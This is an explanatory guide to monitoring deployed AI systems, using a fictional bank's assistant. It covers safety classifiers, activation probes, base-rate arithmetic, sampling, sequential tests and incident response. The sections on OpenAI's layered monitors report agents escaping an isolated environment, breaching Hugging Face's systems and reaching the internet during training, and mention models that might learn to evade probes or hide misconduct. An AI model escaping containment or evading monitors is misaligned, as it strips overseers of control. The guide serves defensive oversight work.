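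The savings are large and clear, but the evidence that the exchange classifier is safer than its predecessor is weaker, because it rests on a count of two weaknesses against 13. Two equally strong systems would produce a split at least this favourable about one time in four. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, although the researchers doubt that this matters much.

Most of the savings in the third system come from its design and from newer, more efficient models. The design's cost per exchange is

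cost = c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two classifiers and e is the share of exchanges that the small one passes to the large one. The small classifier costs about a third as much as the large one and passes on about 10%. If the large one costs 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, of which the small classifier accounts for 77%. Further savings therefore had to come from the classifier that reads everything, and in the final system a probe replaced it.

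In shadow mode, the final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in production traffic. If the original overhead of 23% also applied to the first system in the table, the final one would add a little under 1%. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody found a method that consistently drew highly detailed answers to all eight questions. This is strong evidence of how well the system resists determined attackers with limited time, but it doesn't measure the share of harmful requests the system catches in live traffic. Experts outside the bounty programme did find such methods against the third system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

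OpenAI reported that its models o3 and o4-mini declined 98.7% of risky requests in a simulation of the blocking rule for an earlier monitor, which covered biological and chemical threats (Liberal.gr, *OpenAI*, 2025, in Greek). The simulation did not account for people who try again after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 1.3% chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would have a 48% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but a per-request detection rate can still greatly overstate protection against a persistent user. OpenAI said it would also rely on human monitoring.

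### How activation probes work

An activation probe reads the numbers that a language model computes while it processes a text. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the standard method. Researchers collect labelled examples, record the activity at one layer of the model, and train a logistic regression to predict the label:

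p = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = w · h + b

Here h is the model's activity, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. A z of 5 gives a probability of 0.99, and a z of −1.5 gives 0.18. The probe adds almost no computation because the model computes h anyway. A bank that rents its assistant would depend on the provider's probes.

A single token's score can set off a false alarm. Suppose four neighbouring tokens have z values of −4, −3, 5 and −4. The third alone would trigger an alarm, but the average is −1.5. To reduce such false alarms, Cunningham and colleagues average over a sliding window of tokens during training. Their training labels also apply to a whole exchange. If the exchange turns harmful only in its last sentence, a simple training method would train the probe to score the harmless opening as harmful too. Their method gives more weight to the tokens that matter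 most, so the probe can score the opening as harmless and later text as harmful.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on short texts did poorly on long ones. One reason is that averaging over a long text can hide a short harmful passage. If a 10,000-token document contains 20 harmful tokens with a z of 8 and the rest have a z of −2, the average is −1.98 and the probe doesn't flag it. Taking the highest value instead finds the passage, but makes false alarms more likely as texts get longer. If each token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false spike, a 500-token chat has a false alarm 0.5% of the time and a 50,000-token document 39% of the time. The researchers selected a probe that takes the highest of many local averages, each covering ten tokens. Training on long texts directly gave similar results but cost more than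 ten times as much.

Kramár and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, built their probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which closely resemble requests from people defending their own systems. On their test, which penalises false alarms most heavily, the selected probe performed about as well as the language models Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. It did better still in combination with Flash:

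- If the probe's score is at or below a lower threshold, the request goes ahead.
- If the score is between the thresholds, Flash decides.
- If the score is at or above an upper threshold, the system treats the request as an attack.

Passing 8% of requests to Flash produced fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. Unlike Anthropic's design, this one can flag a request as harmful on the probe's score alone, so the upper threshold has to be strict.

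The work informed Google's use of such probes in public versions of Gemini. The probes read only users' requests, not the model's replies. The new designs did little against attackers who adapt to the defence. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* notes that known attacks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method tested. It adds that Google's and Anthropic's systems are both built to detect misuse by people, so they don't show whether a model could learn during training to evade a probe.

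Probes can also look for broader categories, such as conversations in which a lot is at stake. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* trained probes for this on the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B. On unfamiliar data, they did about as well as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The bank could use such a probe to review a conversation more carefully when a customer mentions eviction than when a customer asks about a card's colour.

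### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1,000,000 uses of an AI system include 100 harmful ones, and a check catches 90% of harmful uses with a false alarm rate of 1%. It raises 90 real alarms. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless uses, or about 10,000. The precision of an alarm, the share of alarms that turn out to be real, is

precision = real alarms / all alarms = 90 / 10,089 ≈ 0.9%

Employees who read the flagged uses would find a real problem in about one of every 112. At three minutes each, reading them all would take about 500 hours.

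A second check on the flagged uses helps a great deal. If it catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, the numbers become:

| Stage | Harmful uses | Harmless uses | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the first check | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by both checks | 81 | About 200 | 29% |

Employees can now read all the remaining cases in about 14 hours. A single check would need a false-alarm rate of 0.02% to do as well. But the two checks together miss 19 cases, nine more than the first check alone.

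The bank can make the first check more sensitive because that check only passes cases on to the second. If a lower threshold raised its catch rate to 98% and its false alarm rate to 5%, the second check would receive about 50,000 cases and flag 88 harmful uses and 1,000 harmless ones. The bank would catch seven more harmful uses but run five times as many second checks and nearly four times as many human reviews. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm. It might be for an assistant that can move money, but not for one that only answers questions.

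The 2% is optimistic if the bank measured it on ordinary traffic. The harmless cases that reach the second check are ones the first has already wrongly flagged, such as a customer who asks how card fraud works because someone has just defrauded her. If the second check also wrongly flags 20% of these, 2,000 false alarms remain and precision drops to about 4%. The bank should measure the second check on cases the first has flagged, and choose two checks that make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and separate classifiers seem to pick up partly different signals, which is why their final system combines them in its second stage.

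Anthropic's published flag rate of 0.05% would mean 500 flags in a million uses. If only 100 of those uses were harmful, at least 400 of the flags would be false, even with perfect detection. This example shows that most flags can be false even when the flag rate is very low. It doesn't measure Anthropic's actual precision, because Anthropic does not know how many exchanges in its traffic are harmful.

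By March 2026, OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal coding agents had been running for five months and had examined tens of millions of agent sessions. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that about 1,000 sessions triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none reached the highest level. That is at most one such alert in 10,000 sessions, whereas a check with a 1% false alarm rate would have raised at least 100,000 alerts. The low count makes human review practical, but it doesn't show how many problems the monitor missed.

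### Sampling what no check has flagged

In the example with 1,000,000 uses, the first check passes about 990,000 harmless uses and ten harmful ones. Employees who read only flagged cases will never see those ten, so the bank also has to examine a random sample of unflagged traffic, as with a judge model. OpenAI does this in its own monitoring, where it sends on 5% of the activity that its probes have passed.

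A 5% sample would contain about 49,500 uses and have a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten missed cases. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to find rare individual cases, but it works well for discovering that a check misses a whole category. If criminals began using the assistant in a new way 2,000 times and the check flagged none of those uses, about 100 would turn up in the sample.

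The sample would give the second check nearly five times as many cases as the first check flagged. If the second check wrongly flagged 2% of these too, the sample would add about 990 false alarms to the 200 from the main route. The true false-alarm rate may be lower, because most unflagged cases are easy. The bank has to count each sampled case 20 times when it estimates totals. OpenAI warns in its account of its alignment measurements that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that detecting rare failures can take prolonged observation, so one clean sample should not reassure the bank much.

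### Reviewing a whole agent session

*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) surveys 262 papers and concludes that developers have to judge an agent on its whole path through a task, because failures often arise from how its planning, memory and tools work together. Of those papers, 105 dealt mainly with behaviour and only 14 with whether evidence about an agent stays valid over time.

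In a session review, a language model reads the record of the task, including messages, tool calls and any reasoning the provider makes available. It can detect, for example, that the assistant looked up 300 addresses when the customer asked about one. It can also clear an alarm from a narrower check, for example by finding that an employee authorised a large refund earlier in the session.

Reviews usually report unsafe actions without blocking them. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes a system that reads sessions after they end and sends suspicious ones to people. For an agent that works for hours, a review at the end may come too late. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused a long-running model, then added monitoring of whole task histories before restoring limited access.

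### OpenAI's layers

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and later breached systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not running its monitors for misaligned behaviour, such as deception or unauthorised action, in those evaluations. OpenAI then expanded its monitoring and described the result in a post on October 29, 2026.

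According to NDTV Profit, the system has four layers, numbered 0 to 3, and each uses more computing power per case than the last. Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which OpenAI has tuned to catch as much as possible, even if that causes false alarms. It passes flagged activity and a random 5% of the rest to Layer 1, where a model checks the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation.

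If Layer 1 finds something suspicious, an investigating agent at Layer 2 reconstructs what happened. It can read the monitored agent's available history and run code in an isolated environment to examine evidence. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security incidents, which may need a quick response, and for behaviour that mainly interests researchers. For sensitive work, Layer 3 compares the conversation with network logs, other system records and past incidents before deciding whether to alert a person. Where Layer 3 does not apply, the Layer 2 security investigator can alert responders directly. Some critical alerts also pause the work automatically.

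Training runs for the most advanced models and internal use of the coding tool Codex skip Layer 0 and go straight to Layer 1. NDTV Profit attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes. Layer 1 checks this activity at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

Coverage and alerts depend on the setting. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, in Spanish, gives the most detailed account of them:

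| Setting | What OpenAI monitors | Who receives an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Every reinforcement-learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra | Security and training teams, at any hour for frontier training |
| Evaluations before release | Every evaluation of such models | Responders, during working hours |
| Internal use of Codex | All traffic | Nobody immediately, because paging is off |
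| Public deployment | Tool use by models above OpenAI's critical cybersecurity threshold, with only partial coverage of the API | The customer, where the service supports it |

OpenAI monitors most work involving models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described monitoring across most internal and external deployment settings, including all internal deployments that use tools.

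The uneven alerts are an example of the base-rate problem. OpenAI says false alarms prevent it from paging staff around the clock for everything. When paging is on, the most urgent alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces a concern. OpenAI also expected staff to pause the activity if they could not show within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. Diario TI reports that OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity automatically.

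According to the August post, monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored, though this varies widely between types of work. That is far more than a probe uses, because language models have to read long records at the later layers. A bank with a simple chat assistant would need less, since most of its sessions are short and involve few actions.

OpenAI also tries to keep its monitoring from teaching models to hide misconduct, which could happen if training penalised them for what their reasoning reveals. When a training example triggers a monitor, OpenAI leaves the model's reward unchanged and keeps the example in training. The monitors run separately from training, and training does not have to wait for an investigation to finish.

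### Two alert times

To test the expanded system, OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour from the July incident. OpenAI says the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the point when they breached Hugging Face's systems in the real incident. In The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the company says it believes responders would have had time to interrupt the agents well before they could access external services.

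The replay is a useful test but an easy one, because OpenAI built the expanded system after studying the same incident. It also doesn't show how many false alarms responders would have had to deal with that day. According to Diario TI, no independent validation of the replay has appeared.

In September, a model in a live training run reached the internet from an environment that should have had no connection. OpenAI says the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Business Today reports the same times and adds that the team could investigate while the run was still underway. This is better evidence than the replay because nobody knew in advance what the system had to find. But it is a single success reported by the developer, and it doesn't show how many similar events the monitors missed.

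Both incidents happened inside OpenAI, one during an evaluation and the other during training, so neither alert time shows how fast monitoring works on public systems. OpenAI has not published detection rates for its monitors, which it tests on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial records. It reports that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those based on GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, partly because it had tuned the monitor's instructions for Sol.

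Outside evidence is limited so far. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system as it stood in July, before most of the expansion. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the reviewers had not verified the fixes. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will next assess monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, which is again a training setting.

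In public deployment, OpenAI does not routinely pass flagged cases to its own reviewers. Where the service supports it, the system can pause a conversation and show the user what it found. Business customers can also have alerts sent to their own security teams. If the bank built an agent on such a model, it would have to confirm that its type of API access is covered, set up the alerts, and assign an employee to answer them.

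## How much to sample, and when a change should raise an alarm

Employees can read only a small part of the bank's traffic, so the bank has to decide how many cases they read and which ones. If a share p of chats breaks a rule, the chance that n randomly chosen chats include at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one chat in 10,000 contains a violation, a random sample of 500 has about a 5% chance of including one. For a 95% chance, employees would have to read about 30,000 chats, which is everything the assistant handles in three days. In general, a 95% chance requires a sample of about 3/p chats, where p is the violation rate. By the same rule, if 500 random chats contain no violation, the bank can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below 3/500, or 0.6%, which still allows up to 60 violations a day. These figures assume that readers recognise every violation. If they catch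 80%, they need to read about 37,500 chats instead of 30,000.

### Oversampling and reweighting

The bank can find more violations with the same effort by reading more of the chats where it expects them. Say 500 of the 10,000 daily chats involve a refund, and 80% of violations occur in those 500. If employees read 400 refund chats and 100 others each day, their chance of seeing at least one violation on a given day rises from 5% to about 47%.

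The sample no longer resembles the traffic, so the bank has to weight each violation it finds:

estimated violations = Σ 1/πᵢ

where the sum covers the violations found and πᵢ is the probability with which the bank selected chat i. A refund chat has a weight of 500/400 = 1.25, and any other chat has a weight of 9,500/100 = 95. Over 30 days, employees might find 20 violations in refund chats and one elsewhere. The estimate is 25 + 95 = 120 violations in 300,000 chats, or 0.04%. Without weights it would be 21 in 15,000, or 0.14%.

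One chat accounts for 95 of those 120 violations. If employees had missed it, the estimate would have been 25. Reading 250 chats of each kind lowers the larger weight to 38 and makes the estimate steadier, but the daily chance of finding a violation drops to about 33%. The bank therefore has to decide whether it mainly wants to find violations or to measure their rate. Either way, it must record the selection probabilities and give every group a probability above zero.

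Monitoring groups separately also helps when only one of them gets worse. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) monitored AI answers with a cheap judge model that graded every answer and a stronger one that graded a sample. After a mild decline in one topic, monitors that tracked each topic separately detected it, but a monitor that pooled all topics never raised an alarm, even when the strong judge graded 30% of the answers. Li also tried raising the sampling rate as evidence of a problem built up. This cost 21% to 28% as much as having the strong judge grade everything, but detection took longer.

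### Fixed limits and control charts

The bank investigates when more than 20 refusal letters in a week are defective. This is a fixed limit. Fixed limits suit requirements that come from a law or a promise to customers, because those requirements apply however the system has performed in the past.

A control chart instead sets the limit from the system's normal variation. About 40 of the assistant's 10,000 daily chats normally fail the refund check. A common choice is three standard deviations above the average:

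40 + 3 × √(10,000 × 0.004 × 0.996) ≈ 59

If chats fail independently of each other, a stable system reaches 59 failures in a day about once a year. The Tuesday with 110 failures would have stood out immediately. But if failures rose to only 46 a day, the chart would take about four weeks on average to raise an alarm, because it tests each day's count separately.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart carries small excesses forward:

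Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 43)

where xₜ is the day's number of failures. At 40 failures a day the sum keeps falling back to zero, and at 46 it grows by about three a day. With an alarm at 32, it detects the rise in about 11 days and raises fewer false alarms than the first chart.

Both calculations are too optimistic if failures come in clusters, for instance when a news story prompts hundreds of similar questions. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore suggests looking for a change in how each score relates to the ones before it. Chauvin and colleagues used a moving baseline, comparing each new reading of a provider's model with the average of the previous 100. This adapts to each system, but it can miss a slow decline because the baseline falls too.

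### Why daily significance tests mislead

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in 5% of cases when nothing has changed. A bank that tests 200 stable measures every day will therefore get

200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms a day

Dividing the 5% threshold by 200 reduces false alarms to about one every 20 days, but each test then needs stronger evidence to raise an alarm, so it detects real changes later.

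Even with a single measure, the 5% false-alarm rate holds only if the bank chooses the sample size in advance and tests once. If it tests fresh data each day, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. If it instead adds new data to the old and tests again, the chance rises more slowly, to about 19% after ten equally spaced tests, but a false alarm is eventually certain if testing continues indefinitely.

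Li ran a test on a rolling window over streams of 1,200 items, repeating it at the 5% significance level with every new observation. Among streams without any change, the test raised a false alarm in 75% on one dataset and 67% on another. Li describes this procedure as standard industry practice.

### A test that allows constant looking

Sequential tests remain valid however often the bank checks them. One kind works like a series of bets against the claim that the system is fine. Suppose the bank tolerates a violation rate of 1%, and employees label a random sample of chats:

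1. The bank starts with €1 of play money.
2. It fixes the odds before anyone reads the next chat. Here, a violation doubles the money, and a clean chat multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, a loss of about 1%.
3. It updates the money after each chat.
4. It raises an alarm if the money reaches €20.

If 12 of the first 500 chats are violations, the money grows to 2¹² × (0.98/0.99)⁴⁸⁸ ≈ €29, so the alarm has gone off. If five are violations, it shrinks to about €0.21.

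At a true rate of exactly 1%, each euro bet returns an average of 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1 euro, so nobody can expect to make money. Mathematicians call a running total with this property a test martingale. If 1,000 people played and each stopped on reaching €20, they would have €1 each on average, so no more than about 50 could have reached €20. The chance that a system within the limit ever sets off the alarm is therefore at most 1/20, even if the bank checks the total after every chat for years.

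The guarantee depends on correct labels, on odds set in advance, and on each sampled chat having at most a 1% chance of being a violation, given everything before it. If the rate is 2% on Mondays and 0.5% on other days, the guarantee fails even though the weekly average is below 1%. It also covers only false alarms, not missed changes. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), which describes tests of this type, notes that fixed odds can work poorly if the actual change differs from the expected one. The odds in the example suit a rate of 2%, which the test detects after roughly 800 chats. At 1.2%, the money tends to shrink and the alarm may never go off. The bank can avoid this by adjusting the odds based on earlier chats.

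A long healthy period causes another problem. After 2,000 chats with only ten violations, the money is down to about two millionths of a euro. If the rate then jumps to 2%, the test needs more than 4,000 chats to reach €20. The remedy is to add a fresh €1 before every chat:

Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁) × result of bet t

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which has a different guarantee, as Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*. If the alarm is set at M = 50,000, a stable system runs for at least 50,000 chats on average before a false alarm, or 100 days if employees label 500 chats a day. False alarms will happen eventually, but the bank can control how often by choosing M.

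A confidence sequence gives the same protection in a form that is easier to plot. It is a running interval that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, contains the true value at every moment. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, used such intervals to detect changes that increase a model's errors while ignoring harmless ones. Their alarm goes off when

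Lₜ > U₀ + ε

where Lₜ is the lower limit for the live error rate, U₀ is the upper limit for the original error rate and ε is the tolerated increase. If the original rate was at most 6% and the bank tolerates two more points, a live estimate of 10% ± 3 raises no alarm, but 10% ± 1.5 does.

The live rate in this rule is an average since launch, so earlier results can hide a recent rise in errors. If a model has an error rate of 10% for 300 days and then 20%, its average since launch takes another 75 days to exceed 12%, even if every error is detected. The bank should restart the average regularly or use a method that looks for a recent change.

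### When correct answers arrive late

Late answers delay an alarm and can make a failing model look healthy. When the bank's payment model flags a fraud, employees confirm it quickly, but the bank learns about a missed fraud only when a customer complains. Suppose customers report 30% of missed frauds within a week. In January the model catches 160 frauds a day and misses 40. After a week the bank knows about 12 of those 40, so the model appears to catch 160 of 172 frauds, or 93%, when it actually catches 80%. In April the model catches 90 a day and misses 110. After a week the bank knows about 33 of those 110, so the model appears to catch 73% when it actually catches 45%.

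The bank can wait until most complaints are in, or estimate the missing ones. Dividing the 33 reported frauds by 0.30 gives 110, the correct number, but this works only if customers still report frauds at the usual speed. They may report small fraudulent purchases later because they take longer to notice them. For loans, where defaults can take two years, the bank has to rely on early signs such as a missed first payment.

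Another option is to combine a few true answers with many that a model supplies. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate the error rate as

model-judged rate on unlabelled cases + (true rate − model-judged rate) on labelled cases

If a judge model flags errors in 8% of unlabelled replies, and in 7.5% of labelled replies whose true error rate is 6%, the estimated error rate is 8 + (6 − 7.5) = 6.5%. The labelled replies correct the judge's bias, so the guarantee against false alarms doesn't depend on the judge being accurate.

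Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered questions, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled answers at each step. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error exceeded the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, a modest improvement on step 530 for labels alone. Both methods took more than 200 steps to detect that the error had exceeded the limit. False alarms stayed below the 15% target. Better judges led to earlier alarms, on average at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with the weakest judge.

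### Detection without any new labels

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model to predict where the deployed model will make large errors. The method uses old labelled data to choose a cut-off for predicted error, then tracks the share of live cases above it. The second model doesn't need to predict errors precisely, as long as it usually ranks cases with large errors above those with small ones. The guarantee against false alarms holds only if cases with high predicted error but low actual error don't become more common in live use.

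The method was tested on US census data, with models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Each model was trained on one state's data from 2014, then applied to the other states and to later years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful changes, on average 427 observations after they began, and about 2% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error detected only 1% of the harmful changes.

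An alarm from this monitor is therefore worth investigating, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that nothing harmful has changed, because the monitor missed half of the harmful changes. Like XPE, it would probably have missed the bank's April frauds, because small purchases at ordinary shops were easy cases in January. In an image test by Zhang and colleagues, the two methods that used labels raised an alarm 160 to 200 steps after the limit was crossed, but a different label-free monitor never raised one.

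### Sequential monitors for language models

When a judge model's scores fall, either the assistant or the judge may have changed. Li distinguishes the two with anchors, a fixed set of 200 answers that people have already graded. The judge regrades one anchor after every five live items. Changes in the assistant cannot affect these answers, so a growing gap between the judge's grades and the human grades suggests that the judge has changed.

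A betting test on the anchors raised false alarms in 3% of streams. On the main dataset it detected 97% of judge changes, with median delays of 120 items for a large artificial shift, 370 for a stricter grading prompt and 498 for a switch to another Gemini model. A CUSUM-type chart, calibrated on extra data to limit false alarms, detected the model switch only 8% of the time. The anchors need enough readings. With 50 anchors and one reading every 20 items, the system wrongly attributed the change to the assistant in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed.

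Zhou and colleagues propose a method that can detect changes the bank hasn't specified in advance. A program identifies possible changes in past texts, then tests whether the next text shows them too. In one version, a language model turns these possible changes into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere. Across three datasets, these adaptive monitors detected changes faster than monitors with a fixed target at the same false-alarm level. The false-alarm guarantee is approximate because the method compares new texts with a limited set of old ones, but 30 old texts were enough in the tests.

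One dataset contained draft clinical notes written by a hospital's AI system in the 60 days before and after a known update. The adaptive monitors detected the update quickly. Answers to the questions showed that clinicians had less need to restructure the notes or delete irrelevant material, and many of the rheumatologists who used the system said it had improved. Treating the change as harmful would have been a mistake, even though the alarm was correct.

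*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) repeatedly sends a fixed set of prompts to a provider's model and accumulates evidence from the replies in the same way. The method needs only the text of the replies, so a bank could use it where a provider does not return the log probabilities that Chauvin and colleagues relied on.

A simple threshold can work as well as a sequential test. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) monitored single outputs as the model produced them, and stopped when a safety score fell below a fixed threshold. They set the threshold using labelled examples. With a false-alarm limit of 5% and 199 safe examples, the threshold may flag at most nine of those examples, because the formula adds one as a margin: (9 + 1)/200 = 5%. This rule performed about as well as more complicated sequential tests and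 raised alarms earlier. On mathematics problems, it flagged wrong solutions about halfway through.

The quality of the score mattered more than the type of test. A classifier trained for the task caught nearly all harmful outputs in one dataset, while a general safety model caught fewer than 80% in another. The 5% false-alarm limit applies to each conversation, so if nearly all of the bank's 10,000 daily chats are safe, it allows about 500 false alarms a day. The bank would need a much stricter limit or a second check.

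### CENTRY's continuous estimate of risk

The methods so far raise an alarm when one measure crosses a limit. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose estimating a system's overall risk continuously and adjusting the system in response. They define risk as expected harm:

R = Σ L(ω) p(ω)

where p(ω) is the probability of an outcome and L(ω) is the harm it causes. For the bank's assistant, a wrong fee might occur in 0.5% of chats and cost €10, and a leaked account might occur once in a million chats and cost €50,000. Each contributes €0.05 per chat, so R is €0.10.

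CENTRY estimates risk without observing these probabilities or harms directly. It predicts the next interaction between the system and its surroundings, measures the error, and infers hidden risk levels that could explain it, one each for the system's data, hardware and models. It updates these levels along with its predictions. If the estimated risk from one component is too high, CENTRY changes how the system uses that component, for example by switching to another model.

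Besides raising an alarm, the proposal suggests a cause and a response. Banerjee and Raju support it with theorems, including bounds on false alarms and detection delay under stated assumptions, and with an illustrative example. A bank would still need to see it work on live traffic. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that behaviour alone may not be enough to identify the component responsible, since bad data and a bad model can produce the same wrong answer. Li's anchors avoid this problem by adding a measurement that either the data or the model can affect, but not both.

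Rare harms are a harder problem. If leaks occurred in one chat in a million, the bank would need about three million chats, or 300 days of traffic, for a 95% chance of seeing even one. Until then, half of the estimated risk would depend mainly on CENTRY's starting assumptions, which come from ratings of the components. The estimate could look precise and change every minute while containing almost no evidence about leaks.

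### Late alarms and ignored alarms

Setting the alarm limit lower detects problems sooner but gives employees more false alarms to investigate. The table shows this trade-off for the refund check if failures rise from their normal level of 40 a day to 50.

| Alarm at | False alarms from one stable measure | False alarms a day from 200 such measures | Average time to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
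| 53 failures | About 10 a year | 5.6 | 3 days |
| 59 failures | About 1 a year | 0.6 | 9 days |
| 66 failures | About 1 in 26 years | 0.02 | 58 days |

The best limit depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose an investigation costs €400, the ten extra failures cost €250 a day, and such a rise happens once a year. The yearly cost is then about €4,800 with a limit of 53, €2,600 with 59 and €14,500 with 66. If the failures exposed account data and cost €5,000 a day, a limit of 53 would be better than 59, because the yearly cost would be €18,000 instead of €43,000.

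This calculation assumes that employees investigate every alarm. If false alarms lead them to open only one in five, they take about 14 days to find the rise with the limit of 53, longer than with the limit of 59 if they opened every alarm. None of the experiments above measured how employees' attention changes over months of false alarms, so the bank should track how many alarms its staff open and how quickly.

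The bank can also start from the number of alarms its staff can handle. If they can investigate two false alarms a week, that is about 100 a year, or one every two years for each of 200 measures. The bank can give more of this allowance to measures of serious harm and put minor changes in a weekly summary. Rao and colleagues describe how often to check, and how to divide the work between software and people, as open questions.

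## What happens after an alarm

An alarm means only that a measure has crossed a limit. The bank's staff still have to find out whether something is wrong, stop the harm, repair the fault and decide when the system can return to normal service.

### One alarm from start to finish

On the Tuesday when 110 of the assistant's chats failed the refund check instead of the usual 40, the count would have passed the control chart's limit of 59 shortly before 1 p.m. if failures arrived evenly through the day. The first step is triage, in which an employee decides whether the alarm is real and how urgent it is. She reads 20 of the failures and finds that 16 really do promise a refund, so the assistant has probably made about 47 such promises since midnight. Each concerns a fee of about €35, and no account data has leaked. The bank should act that afternoon, but it does not need to shut the assistant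 down.

She also copies the affected chats, the assistant's instructions and the version numbers before anyone changes them. Platforms can delete evidence after a set period. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study of monitoring for radiology AI, could analyse the models' output values at only one of two sites, because the other site's raw data had passed the platform's retention period.

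The engineer on duty should contain the problem before fully diagnosing it, by switching the refund check from reporting to blocking. An employee then reads each reply that fails the check before the customer does, which at Tuesday's rate means four or five replies an hour. Promises that the check doesn't detect will still reach customers.

The cause could be the assistant's instructions, the supplier's model, the documents the assistant consults, the judge model or the customers' questions. The failures started to rise at 6 p.m. on Monday, when a colleague added a line telling the assistant to reassure customers who complain about fees. Monday ended with about 57 failures, just under the limit. The timing suggests that the new line is the cause, but the supplier could have updated its model the same evening. The engineer therefore takes 200 refund questions from the previous week and runs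 them on the current model, once with the old instructions and once with the new ones. The number of replies that promise a refund rises from 14 to 38, a difference of 12 percentage points with a margin of error of about 6.5. Everything except the instructions was the same in both runs, so the new line is very probably the cause.

Rolling back the instructions takes minutes, but it also removes the new overdraft fee that was in Monday's edit, so the assistant quotes last month's fee until somebody adds the new one back. The rollback does nothing for customers who already have a promise in writing. The bank has to find them, including those from Monday evening, and either pay them or correct the mistake.

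Staff then rewrite the line about reassurance and rerun the same 200 questions, along with the standing tests for fee warnings and other rules. If 13 replies promise a refund, the new wording is about as good as the old. A trial in shadow mode can follow. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes the same step in hospitals, where every model goes through "silent-mode validation" before clinicians see its results. Each model also carries a label listing its known failure modes and the date of its last revalidation.

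The bank returns the new instructions to service in stages, starting with a quarter of all chats, or 2,500 a day. It expects 10 failures a day at the normal rate and 27 or 28 if the fault is back. If it stops the trial at 20 failures in a day, it would stop a healthy version on fewer than one day in 200 and a version with the old fault on about 94% of days. With 5% of chats, the expected numbers are 2 and 5.5, and a similarly strict limit of 7 would catch the fault on 31% of days. A smaller trial exposes fewer customers to a possible fault but has to run longer to detect it.

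### Choosing a response, and who may order it

The times and roles below are estimates for the fictional bank.

| Response | Takes effect in | Main cost | Side effects | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Minutes, if staff are free | About 25 hours of reading a day for all 500 refund chats | Customers wait, and tired readers miss violations | Shift leader in customer service |
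| Narrower permissions | Minutes | Employees take over the blocked tasks | Customers lose useful functions | Engineer on duty |
| Routing to another model | Minutes, if the bank has tested the other model | A second contract and a second set of tests | The other model has its own faults, and the judge's known error rates may not apply to it | Engineer on duty, from an approved list |
| Rollback | Minutes to a day | Low, if the earlier version still exists | Old faults return and wanted changes disappear | Engineer on duty, who informs the system's owner |
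| Retraining | Weeks or months | High: data, computing and validation | Behaviour that worked before may break | The owner proposes it and independent validators approve it |
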